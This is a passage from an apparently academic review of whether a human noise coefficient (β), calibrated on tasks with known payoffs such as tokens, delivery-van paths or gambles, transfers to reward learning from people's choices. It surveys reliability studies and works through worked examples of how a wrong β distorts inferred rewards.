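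This makes the estimate of β depend heavily on which calibration questions are used. If we ignore the option of buying neither token, the best-fitting β in the paid version with a calculator is about 0.13 per pound for all nine pairs, but 0.46 for the six that people usually got right. This difference is larger than the effect of the oath.

In *When does real become consequential in non-hypothetical choice experiments?*, Chavez, Palma and Nayga (2018) tried a simpler version on 152 people recruited through newspaper advertisements. The resale value depended only on shape and colour, and everyone did a practice round. Here payment did help, as the hypothetical group made the fewest correct choices. Scores on a numeracy quiz didn't predict accuracy, but scores on the cognitive reflection test did. Chavez and colleagues use this test, three questions that each invite a quick wrong answer, to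 measure attention. The people who scored lowest on it chose no better when paid. At least in this simpler task, errors seem to come more from inattention than from poor arithmetic.

### Comparing paths under a taught reward

Researchers in reward learning have run similar experiments with paths instead of tokens. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a reward function in dollars, then showed them pairs of short paths for a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took $1 away. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. Participants first drove the van to learn these values. They were paid a flat $5, so the dollar values were only instructions, as in Ghosal and colleagues' user study.

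Nearly all learning systems assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards along each path. Knox and colleagues suspected that people also consider where a path leads. Two paths may each cost $2, but a van that has moved towards its destination is in a better position than one that has moved away. They therefore proposed a measure called regret, which is how much a path reduces the best total the van could have achieved. If V is the best total available from a given square, and moves have no random effects, then

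regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)].

The fitted β depends on whether we measure paths by partial return or by regret. Suppose two paths start from the same square, and path A picks up one more coin and ends two squares closer to the destination. A's partial return is $1 higher. Its regret is $3 lower, because ending closer also saves $1 for each of the two squares. If a person picks A 80% of the time, β is 1.39 per dollar of partial return, but 0.46 per dollar of regret.

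Both models fit this pair perfectly, but their predictions differ for other pairs. If A has the extra coin but ends two squares further from the destination, the first model still predicts that the person picks A 80% of the time, while the second predicts 39%. A calibration therefore needs pairs in which the two measures rank the options differently.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people and fitted a separate scale for each measure, which is equivalent to fitting a separate β. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.573 compared with 0.620 (lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.693). Neither measure predicted them very well, since a model would also get a loss of 0.573 if it assigned a probability of 56% to every answer people actually gave.

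A more flexible model, with a separate coefficient for each part of the regret formula, reduced the loss to 0.548. The coefficients were 0.34 for the rewards along the path, 0.32 for the best total still available at its end, and −0.18 for the best total available at its start. Under regret, all three would have the same size, and under partial return, the last two would be zero. People gave almost as much weight to where a path led as to what it earned, but only about half as much to where it began, so a single β can't describe how they weighted the three parts.

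These figures also come from a selected group. Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and 35 more who preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The exclusions make sense in a study of how people compare paths, but they probably removed many of the people whose choices were noisiest. A coefficient estimated from the remaining 50 would be too high for a target task where everyone's answers are used.

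Choosing the wrong measure does more damage than getting the scale wrong. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, examines what happens when people compare regret but the system assumes they compare partial return. The system then mistakes the optimal advantage, which is how far each move falls short of the best one available, for reward. In the delivery game, a move towards the destination costs $1 but has an advantage of zero, so the system would treat it as free. A move directly away also costs $1 but has an advantage of −2. Multiplying these advantages by a different β can't turn them back into the rewards.

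### Changing what people compare

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's comparisons closer to the measure that a system assumes. In one experiment, they showed each path's partial return or regret beside it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures. In a third, they repeated this training but then asked people about a new game, with a spaceship and different rewards. In the last, they changed only the wording of the question. All the participants knew the reward function.

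The table shows how often people chose the path that was better by a given measure, first in a control group and then in a group that the researchers had steered towards that measure.

| Method | Partial return: control, steered | Regret: control, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
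| Rewording the question | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

In every control group, people's choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return. In the training experiment, the rates were 68.8% for regret and 53.7% for partial return. If every pair differed by 1 on either measure, these rates would correspond to a β of 0.79 for regret and 0.15 for partial return. The real gaps varied, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the same person could look fairly reliable or almost random depending on the formula.

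Changing a few words in the question can also change the coefficient. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" When the researchers instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, agreement with partial return rose from 54.8% to 65.2%, which raises β from 0.19 to 0.63 in the same illustration. Agreement with regret was about the same in the group that answered a question about better decision-making as in the control group, where it was 69.9%.

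Except in the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had to replace many participants who failed the comprehension checks. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group they taught to use regret.

The experiment with a new game directly tests whether a way of comparing options transfers. People who had learned to compare partial return in the delivery game kept doing so in the space game, where 86.3% of their choices agreed with it, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training in regret had no such effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it was too tiring, since these participants found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at the calculation. The result on partial return gives some hope that a researcher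 could teach people a specific way to compare options, calibrate β for that method, and have them keep using it on new rewards.

The control groups also suggest that errors grow with the payoffs. An ordinary move cost 1 point in the delivery game and 5 in the space game. With a fixed coefficient of 0.34 per point, close to the ones Knox and colleagues fitted, people would choose the better option 58% of the time when the difference was 1 point and 85% of the time when it was 5. But agreement with regret was only slightly higher in the space game, 72.9% compared with 68.8%. The games had different maps and different participants, so this is weak evidence.

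People can learn to use a measure without agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2, while people trained in regret averaged 6.3 for their own measure. If participants follow a rule they only partly agree with, their choices may be easier to model but reveal less about what they want.

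### Slips and doubts

Everyone in these experiments knew what the options were supposed to be worth. Vossler and McKee (2006) explain in *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms* that people surveyed about an unfamiliar good first have to form a value for it and then report that value. Assigned values remove the first step, so the remaining errors are slips, such as adding wrongly, forgetting what a blue token is worth, or not paying attention. Someone choosing between two flats can make slips too, but may also be unsure how much a garden matters to them.

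Under some conditions, a single β can account for both slips and doubts. Suppose slips cause a person to misjudge the difference between two options by a random amount with a standard deviation of £2, which corresponds to a β of about 0.91 per pound. If doubt adds a separate random error with a standard deviation of £3, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or £3.61, and β falls to about 0.50. The logit rule still describes the choices approximately, but the β estimated from assigned values is too high. A system that kept using 0.91 would infer differences in reward only 55% as large as the real ones.

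This calculation assumes that the doubt produces a new error each time, but people may make the same error repeatedly. Someone who overestimates how much they would use a garden will favour flats with gardens in every comparison. Their answers will be consistent, so they will look like a careful chooser, and the system will learn the overestimate as part of their reward. Asking the same questions again wouldn't expose the problem, because repetition only reveals errors that vary between answers.

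### Whether one coefficient can cover both

There is good reason to expect some overlap, because people have to read the options, combine several features and pick an answer whether the values are assigned or their own. Jacquemet and colleagues designed the tokens to match the usual assumption in choice surveys that an option's value is the sum of the values of its features. If inattention causes most of the mistakes with tokens, as Chavez and colleagues' results suggest, the same people may well be inattentive when they choose for themselves.

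The truth oath also seems to affect both kinds of choice. Jacquemet and colleagues report that in earlier auctions, people bid more sincerely under oath with either assigned or home-grown values. They also cite a survey about home-grown values by de Magistris and Pascucci, in which an oath could narrow the gap between hypothetical and real choices. This suggests that people report both kinds of value in a similar way. These results don't show how much noise comes from forming the value, and the survey had no known values to check the answers against.

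Jacquemet and colleagues anticipate the objection that arithmetic with tokens is too abstract to represent choices about real goods. They reply that health care and environmental protection often have no market in which to observe real choices, and that real choices needn't be rational either, since people paid to choose the best token often failed to. This is a fair defence of testing a survey method with tokens, but it doesn't show that people make errors of the same size in both settings, which we would need to know to transfer β.

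When people use their own ("home-grown") values, they tend to say they would pay more than they really do. Chavez and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier studies, which found that hypothetical answers overstated values by factors of 1.35 and 3.16. With assigned values, this effect is often absent. Vossler and McKee cite an experiment in which people voted on whether to buy a good with an assigned value. They voted against their own interest 16.1% of the time when the payment was real and 16.8% when it was hypothetical, mostly when a mistake would have cost them no more than $1.

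Vossler and McKee found no such overstatement in their own experiment with 264 students either. An obvious explanation is that much of the overstatement happens while people are forming a value, for instance because they want to be seen to care about the environment. But assigned values don't always remove it. Vossler and McKee also cite an auction in which people with assigned values bid too much when payment was hypothetical. β can't correct a tendency to overstate, because that tendency is a bias in one direction.

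Vossler and McKee also tried to reproduce some of the doubt in the laboratory by using uncertain values in half of their design. Instead of an exact amount, a participant received a range $2 wide, and a die roll after the vote determined where in that range the value fell. Participants' stated certainty reflected this uncertainty only roughly. Researchers could use such ranges in a calibration to measure how β changes when people don't know exactly what an option is worth. But a participant who wants the highest average payoff can use the middle of the range, while someone who doesn't know how much they would enjoy a garden has no range to start from.

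People may also choose more reliably when they act on their own values than on assigned ones. They have to look up or remember that a square is worth £6, but they don't need to work out whether they prefer coffee to tea. Someone who often confuses the token values may order the same drink every morning without hesitation. A β measured on tokens would then be too low for their drink choices, and the system would infer a stronger preference for coffee than they really have. So we can't treat the coefficient from an assigned task as an upper limit for choices based on people's own values.

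### How to measure both in the same people

The most useful evidence would come from people who make both kinds of choice. *Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice* (Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2023) compares a choice experiment with three types of auction, using both home-grown and induced values. Comparing β is harder than comparing formats because nobody knows the correct answer when people choose food for themselves, so accuracy, the measure used for the tokens, can't be calculated for those choices.

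Repeating questions solves only part of this problem. If a person picks A over B with probability P each time, independently, their answers to the same question asked twice will differ with probability 2P(1 − P). A reversal rate of 32% therefore means they choose their more frequent answer 80% of the time. As before, this choice probability determines only the product of β and the reward gap.

Varying the prices can separate the two, just as varying the payments can when people's costs are unknown. The rate at which the log odds of choosing a meal fall as its price rises gives one β, and the same price changes for a token give a second β in the same unit. Both sets of choices should have real consequences and similar prices, so that a difference in stakes doesn't explain the result. The researcher should also estimate the slope separately for each person. If some people love fish and others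 hate it, a small price change will affect few of their choices, and the group will appear to have a low β even if everyone chooses carefully.

Similar slopes for most people would be much better evidence for transfer than a high score on tokens. If the slope for meals were consistently half the slope for tokens, a researcher could at least correct for the difference in similar tasks. But even equal slopes wouldn't rule out errors people make about their own tastes that stay the same from one question to the next. Someone who always overestimates how much they will enjoy fish can respond to its price just as reliably as someone who knows exactly what they like.

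## Whether people who are noisy in one task are noisy in another

To compare a person's β for tokens with their β for meals, a researcher needs data from that person on several tasks. Psychologists, who call β the inverse temperature, have collected data like this, mostly in the hope that fitted coefficients could help explain or diagnose mental illness. Their results also bear on the game experiments, where letting λ differ between players improved the fit, but a good fit in one game doesn't show that the same players would be noisy in another.

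A person's coefficient may be stable over time, staying much the same when they repeat a task weeks later, and it may also be stable across tasks. Reward learning needs both, because a system calibrates the coefficient on one task and uses it later on a different one. Stability over time doesn't guarantee stability across tasks, since someone who makes many mistakes with tokens every time may still choose meals consistently.

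### How researchers measure stability

Researchers usually measure stability over time by giving people the same task twice and correlating the two sets of estimates. Many use the intraclass correlation, which has two versions. Suppose three people have coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 in the first session and 2, 3 and 4 in the second. The consistency version ignores a shift that is the same for everyone, so it equals 1. The agreement version counts the shift as error and equals 0.67.

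To measure stability across tasks, researchers correlate people's coefficients on one task with their coefficients on another. They can also use regression to predict one from the other, which lets them control for age or other differences between people.

Imprecise estimates, like those from only 20 choices, make all these correlations too low. One remedy is joint estimation, which fits both sessions or both tasks in a single model and estimates the correlation between people's true coefficients directly. Another is to simulate people whose coefficients are identical in both tasks. The correlation between their fitted coefficients is the highest we could expect from real people with the same amount of data.

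### The same task weeks later

Some of the most stable estimates come from gambles with known payoffs. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) had about 50 people choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble in two sessions, two weeks apart. They first estimated where each person found the two equally attractive, then offered 120 choices around that point. Agreement between the two sessions' inverse temperatures was 0.80, and the correlation was 0.91 when estimated jointly. The average inverse temperature did rise in the second session, perhaps because of practice.

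Using each person's estimates from the first session, the model assigned an average probability of 68% to the choices that person made in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse with other people's estimates, so the differences between people were real. But the predictions also used each person's risk aversion and loss aversion, so the result doesn't show how much β alone contributed.

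Other experiments with gambles found less stability. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, Chung, Kadlec and colleagues (2017) had people make nine paid choices at each of up to four visits, about five and a half weeks apart. The correlation between visits averaged 0.48 for people without depression and 0.57 for people with it. Nine choices are very few for estimating β, so the true stability may be higher. Earlier studies that Mkrtchian and colleagues cite found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6.

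The result can also depend heavily on how the researcher fits the model. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, analysed 64 people's choices between 138 pairs of lotteries in each of two sessions, a week apart. In one of their models, the coefficient's correlation between sessions was 0.74 when they fitted each person separately, but 0.29 when they used a hierarchical method, which pulls unusual estimates towards the group average. A few people had very high coefficients in both sessions, and the hierarchical method removed much of the difference between their coefficients and everyone else's.

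### Three learning tasks

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested how stable model parameters are across tasks. In one session, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty, but the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the picture task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and every correct answer earned a reward.

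The researchers fitted a learning model to each task. They measured decision noise as 1/β in the first two tasks and by a similar parameter in the third. The models also had learning rates, which set how much one outcome changes a person's estimate of an option's value. The table shows how well each parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another among people of the same age. A value of 0.28 means that someone one standard deviation noisier than average in one task was typically 0.28 standard deviations noisier than average in the other. A dash means the researchers didn't estimate that parameter for at least one of the two tasks.

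| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after good outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after bad outcomes | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Decision noise carried over significantly between the butterfly task and both the box and picture tasks, but not between the box and picture tasks, which have the least in common. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that learning rates did not generalize. This is clearest for the learning rate after bad outcomes, which fell until about age 13 to 15 and then rose again in the box task, but rose steadily into early adulthood in the picture task. The learning rate after good outcomes did carry over to some extent, between the same pairs of tasks as decision noise.

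The researchers simulated people with the same parameters in every task to find the highest correlations that imprecise measurement would allow. For decision noise, the real correlations were significantly below this ceiling in two of the three pairs of tasks, so how noisy people are relative to one another seems to change between those tasks. The correlation between the butterfly and picture tasks was not significantly below the ceiling, so imprecise measurement could explain why it was weak.

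Attention may be most of what carries over between tasks. Eckstein and colleagues found that the main pattern across all their data was general engagement, with some people missing fewer trials, responding faster and choosing more accurately throughout. These people also had lower decision noise in all three tasks. This agrees with Chavez and colleagues' finding that attention predicted accuracy with tokens when numeracy didn't. But everyone did the three tasks in one sitting, so a tired or bored participant would look noisy in all of them. The relationship might be weaker for a system that calibrates on one day and learns rewards on another.

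### Five tasks and a retest

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison, in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*. They gave 548 people in the UK five tasks in an online session of about 70 minutes, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later.

In the bandit task, people chose among four doors whose chances of gain and loss kept changing. In the explore task, they chose between two slot machines, each paying either a fixed or a variable reward. In the gamble task, they chose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble, with all the amounts on the screen. In the effort task, they decided whether to sort digits for a given number of points. In the reward bias task, they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and one answer was more likely to earn a reward than the other.

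Pike and colleagues describe the stability over time as good to excellent, but this depends on joint estimation. The correlation between sessions, averaged over all the parameters, was 0.64 with joint estimation and 0.43 with ordinary estimates, which counts only as fair on the scale they use. In the reward bias task, three of the four parameters had no stability with either method. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found only poor to moderate stability in two learning tasks, although its simulations showed that the method would have detected good stability.

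Among the parameters that should measure the same thing in different tasks, only those resembling an inverse temperature were related. The strongest correlation was between the bandit and explore tasks, at −0.227. It is negative because the explore parameter runs in the opposite direction. Joint estimation raised its magnitude to 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.43. The gamble and explore tasks were also significantly related. Learning rates, which only two of the models included, were not significantly related.

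Pike and colleagues then tested the correlation between every pair of parameters. Apart from those between inverse temperatures, four correlations between tasks remained significant after correction for the 153 comparisons, and all four were small.

| First parameter | Second parameter | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit: how fast the values of gains fade | Explore: response to a difference in value | 0.156 |
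| Effort: sensitivity to reward | Explore: response to a difference in uncertainty | −0.176 |
| Reward bias: sensitivity to instructions | Explore: response to a difference in uncertainty | −0.184 |
| Reward bias: learning rate | Explore: response to a difference in uncertainty | −0.190 |

A factor analysis, which looks for groups of parameters that vary together, suggested a common factor for inverse temperature. But in the data from the second session, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than grouping them by what they were meant to measure, though neither grouping fitted well.

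### How much a correlation of 0.35 helps

A correlation of 0.35 means that people's coefficients on one task explain about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variance in their coefficients on the other. With the ordinary estimate of 0.23, the share is 5%. The 0.35 is for the strongest pair of tasks, and it applies to people's true coefficients, which a calibration can only estimate.

If coefficients follow a bell curve in both tasks and their correlation is 0.35, the noisier of two randomly chosen people on the first task is also noisier on the second 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated. A system that gives more weight to annotators who did well in calibration would be relying on this slight advantage.

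The gain for an individual estimate is similarly small. Suppose that the average β on the target task is 1.39, and that the natural logarithm of β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. Without a calibration, the 95% range for a new person's β is 0.52 to 3.7. If the person scored one standard deviation above average on the calibration task, the best estimate rises to 1.66, but the range is still sixfold, from 0.66 to 4.1.

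Using the calibration can make a system's predictions worse. Let z₁ and z₂ be a person's scores on the two tasks, each measured in standard deviations from that task's average, and let r be the correlation between them. The table gives the average squared error of three ways to predict z₂.

| Prediction of z₂ | Average squared error | Error when r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| The group average, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
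| The calibration score, z₁ | 2 − 2r | 1.30 |
| The calibration score scaled down, r·z₁ | 1 − r² | 0.88 |

If the correlation is below 0.5, treating everyone as average gives better estimates than assuming that each person is as far from average on the target task as they were in calibration. The system can fix this by moving each estimate part of the way back to the average. With a correlation of 0.35, calibration starts to help once the estimates move more than 30% of the way back, and it helps most at 65%. The system needs to know the correlation roughly to choose how far to move them.

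### Why a correlation doesn't show that the number transfers

All these calculations assume that the average β on the target task is known. A correlation compares people with each other, so it can't be used to estimate this average. Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that two sets of measurements can be perfectly correlated even when the absolute differences between them are large.

Eckstein and colleagues found an average 1/β of 0.33 in the box task and 0.095 in the butterfly task, which correspond to β values of about 3 and 10.5. Decision noise was more strongly related between these two tasks than between any other pair, yet a system that used the average β from the box task in the butterfly task would infer gaps in value 3.5 times too large. The parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

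Smaller changes to a task can also change the coefficient. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), 30 people made choices under different time limits, and their inverse temperature rose steadily as they got more time. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) found that changing the physical demands of a learning task shifted people's choices but preserved the differences between people. A calibration under one set of conditions could then predict who will be noisier under the other, but not how noisy they will be.

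β can also transfer well when the correlation is zero. If everyone's β were between 1.35 and 1.43 on both tasks, there would be hardly any differences to predict, so the correlation could be zero, yet a β of 1.39 would work for everyone. This is a realistic concern with laboratory tasks. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* points out that tasks become popular when they produce the same effect in nearly everyone, which makes them poor at distinguishing people. To judge whether β transfers, we therefore need its average and spread on each task as well as the correlation.

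### Noise in tasks that involve learning

In most of these tasks, people didn't see the payoffs and had to learn them from experience. A typical model keeps an estimated value V for each option and updates it after each outcome:

new V = V + a·(outcome − V),

where a is the learning rate. The estimated values then take the place of the rewards in the logit rule. Nobody can observe these values, so if the model is wrong about how a person learns, it will mistake some of their sensible choices for noise.

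Suppose a person values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5, tries B, and receives 1. If their learning rate is 0.8, B's value rises to 0.9, so they choose B again. In a model with a learning rate of 0.2, B's value rises only to 0.6, still below A's, so the second choice of B counts as a mistake. Enough choices like this will lower the fitted β, even though each one is for the option the person values more.

A simple model also counts exploration as noise, even though it is sensible to occasionally try the option that looks worse to check whether it has improved. In Eckstein and colleagues' study, fitted noise was higher in the box task, where the coin kept moving and checking was useful, than in the butterfly task. Some of the difference in β may therefore come from people adapting to the task. Noise in the butterfly task was also related to several parameters of the box task. The tendency to repeat earlier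 choices in the box task predicted it at least as well as box-task noise did (coefficients of −0.19 and 0.14, respectively).

When people choose between tokens or paths whose values are all displayed, they have nothing to learn and no reason to explore. Correlations in noise between learning tasks may therefore underestimate the correlations between tasks with displayed values, because each learning task adds its own errors. They could also overestimate them, if people who like to explore do so in every learning task and look noisy as a result.

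### Choices with the payoffs on display

Evidence from tasks without learning is more limited. In Pike and colleagues' study, people's inverse temperature in the gamble task, which displayed its payoffs, was related to their inverse temperature in the explore task. *Identifying relationships between cognitive processes across tasks, contexts, and time* (2019) gave 110 people three decision tasks in one session, including searches for a target of a particular colour and shape. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 for accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.51 for response times. Accuracy is not β, but these figures suggest that removing the need to learn about rewards doesn't make people's noisiness much more consistent across tasks.

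*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* made a much smaller change to the task. It used data from 37 people who chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, in three sets of 100 questions with different amounts and delays. The researchers fitted 11 models to each set. Of the 37 parameters in these models, only 5 to 9 were clearly correlated between any two sets. Only two were correlated across all three, and both measured a bias towards the earlier payment rather than noise. The true correlations may be higher, because the sample was small and simulations showed that these questions measured many of the parameters poorly. Still, a researcher can't assume that a coefficient transfers just because the question format stays the same.

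Risk preferences also vary between tasks. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* measured 198 people's preferences with four common methods and found that, on average, a person's results agreed in less than half of the comparisons between methods. This matters for β because its estimate depends on how the model converts money into utility. In one of Scheibehenne and Pachur's models, the estimates of β and of the exponent that shapes the utility curve had a correlation of −0.92, so a high β was hard to distinguish from a high exponent.

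For example, suppose a person picks €10 over €5 80% of the time. If utility is the square root of money, the utility gap is 0.93 and β is 1.50. If utility is money to the power of 0.8, the gap is 2.69 and β is 0.52. If a researcher fits the first curve to one task and the second to another, β will seem to have fallen by almost two thirds, even though the person chooses between these amounts equally reliably in both. Before concluding that someone has become noisier, a researcher should fit both tasks with the same utility curve, or compare the two fitted models' predicted choice rates for the same pair of options.

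## Using a calibrated coefficient on unknown rewards

Suppose calibration gives a β of 1.39, but the person's true β on the target task is 0.35. If the person picks one option 80% of the time, the system infers that this option is worth 1 more than the other. The real gap is ln 4 divided by 0.35, or about 4. The table repeats the calculation for other choice rates.

| How often the person picks the better option | Gap inferred with β = 1.39 | True gap with β = 0.35 |
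|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| 95% | 2.12 | 8.41 |

Every inferred gap is too small by the same factor of about 4, so the options stay in the right order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves this for any set of comparisons that share one coefficient and have no defaults. The fitted rewards are then the true rewards multiplied by a constant. If the system has no prior beliefs about the rewards and only needs to find the option or plan with the highest total, it makes the same choice with any positive β.

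### Rewards weighed against outside costs

The size of the inferred rewards matters when a system compares them with something it didn't infer from choices, such as a price. Suppose a travel assistant infers that a direct flight is worth £10 more to a traveller than a connecting one, when the true difference is £40. If the direct flight costs £25 more, the assistant wrongly books the connecting one.

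The mistake disappears if the assistant also learns from the same choices how much the traveller cares about price. A wrong β then shrinks the inferred importance of £1 and of a direct flight by the same factor. The amount the traveller would pay for a direct flight is the ratio of the two, so it stays correct. A designer who can include price in the comparisons doesn't need a calibrated β to make this trade-off.

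Many RLHF methods for training language models also subtract a separate penalty from the reward when the model departs from its original behaviour. Dividing the rewards by four then has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by four, unless the method rescales the rewards first.

### When a wrong β changes the ranking

When a robot learns from several kinds of feedback, β can be correct for one kind and wrong for another. Suppose a person values keeping the robot away from fragile objects at 2 and finishing quickly at 1. The robot learns about speed from comparisons, using the correct β, and about fragile objects from demonstrations, using a β four times too high. It infers values of 1 for speed and 0.5 for avoiding fragile objects, so it passes too close to them to save time.

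Treating all annotators as equally reliable causes a similar problem. Suppose A is either better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and both are equally likely at first. Each answer then adds β to the log-odds in favour of the chosen option. If a careful annotator with a β of 2 picks A and three careless ones with a β of 0.5 pick B, the total is 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A is probably better. If the system instead gives everyone a β of 1, the total is 1 for A and 3 for B, so it wrongly favours B.

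With a prior, the value of even a single β can affect which option the system favours. Suppose the system's prior makes B ten times as likely as A to be the better option, and one person then picks A twice. With the true β of 0.35, the two answers double the odds for A, so B is still favoured at about 5 to 1. With a β of 1.39, they multiply the odds for A by 16, and the system favours A instead.

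If the size of the reward is fixed in advance, a wrong β can distort the inferred weight of a feature on which the system has no data. Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions whose weight vectors have length 1. Suppose such a function has two features with positive weights, and the person has so far compared only options that differ by one unit of the first feature, picking the better one 80% of the time. If the person's β is 2, the first weight is 0.69, which leaves 0.72 for the second. A system that assumes β is 4 infers weights of 0.35 and 0.94. It would conclude that the second feature matters almost three times as much as the first, though the person cares about both nearly equally.

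### Questions of unequal difficulty

The ranking can also go wrong when β differs between questions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three items, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to notice, while A's advantages are hard to see. In one version of the example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if we fit one reward per item with a single β of 1, and use each pair equally often, B gets a higher reward (1.11) than A (0.98), with C at 0, because people choose B over C much more often than they choose A over C.

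More answers to the same questions would not correct this ranking, but the researcher can detect the problem without knowing any rewards. If there were a single β and no defaults, the log odds of choosing A over B plus the log odds of choosing B over C would equal the log odds of choosing A over C. Here the first two add up to 2.4, but the third is 0.4.

The paper applies this check to people's votes on language models in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, inconsistencies of this kind accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). So a single score per model can't explain the votes exactly, though the misfit is small. The votes combine different people and prompts, so the inconsistencies could come from differences in taste as well as differences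 in β. Passing the check wouldn't show that a calibrated β is right, because a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere creates no inconsistency.

### Too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues argue that when a system can't estimate β accurately, it should err on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

1. If a person always makes the best choice, the true reward function is among those that fit the choices best, whatever β the system assumes.
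2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the system becomes in its inferred reward.
3. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The main danger of a high β is that one or two mistakes can make the system all but rule out the true reward function. Suppose someone chooses between two options and picks the one whose true reward is lower by 2. Under the true reward function, the probability of this choice is 33% if the assumed β is 0.35, 6% if it is 1.39, and about 1 in 20,000 if it is 5.

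The proof of the second proposition covers the extreme values of β. When β is zero, the system keeps its prior after observing a choice. When β is infinite, it rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

The first proposition is too strong as stated. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2, and the person correctly picks A. With an assumed β of 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 55%, but a function that makes A better by 1 gives it 73% and so fits better. The true function always gives a perfect chooser's answer a probability of at least 50%, but this doesn't guarantee the best fit. Varied questions reduce the problem when all candidate functions have the same length, because a function that exaggerates some gaps must understate others.

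The simulations support the practical advice better than the proofs do. When simulated people followed the logit rule, underestimating β hardly increased regret, while overestimating it increased regret substantially. With demonstrations from short-sighted choosers, raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 worsened the results, and lowering it to 0.5 brought them closer to the results with a fitted β.

### Where erring low stops being safe

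Regret measures only whether the inferred reward leads to good behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues also measured how far the inferred tile values were from the true ones, and this error did increase when the assumed β was too low. They point out that very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. But if the travel assistant uses a β of 0.35 when the true one is 1.39, it infers that a convenience worth £10 is worth £40, and overspends.

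A low β also makes a system slow to abandon a mistaken prior. In the earlier example, where the prior favoured B by 10 to 1, a system using a β of 1.39 switches to favouring A after two answers for A. With a β of 0.35, it needs seven. Slower updating is useful when people's answers are unreliable, but wastes their time when they are careful.

Underestimating β for only some people or some kinds of feedback reduces their weight relative to the rest. If the system underestimates the careful annotator's β but not the careless ones', the careless majority can again outweigh the careful annotator. Underestimating everyone's β by the same factor avoids this problem.

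The advice is least reliable when the system chooses which questions to ask. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A default of 1 made demonstrations look much more informative than they were and comparisons look less informative. Correcting the β used to choose questions mattered more than correcting the β used to interpret answers. The reverse was true in another simulation, where the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, because the system treated very noisy answers as almost error-free.

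Even if β is the same for all kinds of feedback, the best kind to ask for depends on its value. When people are reliable, demonstrations teach the system more than comparisons do, because each demonstration is a choice among many possibilities. Unreliable people often demonstrate something uninformative, but a comparison can limit them to two options that distinguish the candidate rewards. A system that assumes too low a β may therefore keep asking for comparisons when a demonstration would teach it more.

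### Measuring transfer

Before reusing a β, a researcher can measure how well such estimates have carried over between tasks with known payoffs. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides a method for this. It uses data from several domains, which could be groups of people, experiments or tasks. The researcher fits a model in one domain, measures its average prediction error in another (the transfer error), and repeats this for every pair of domains.

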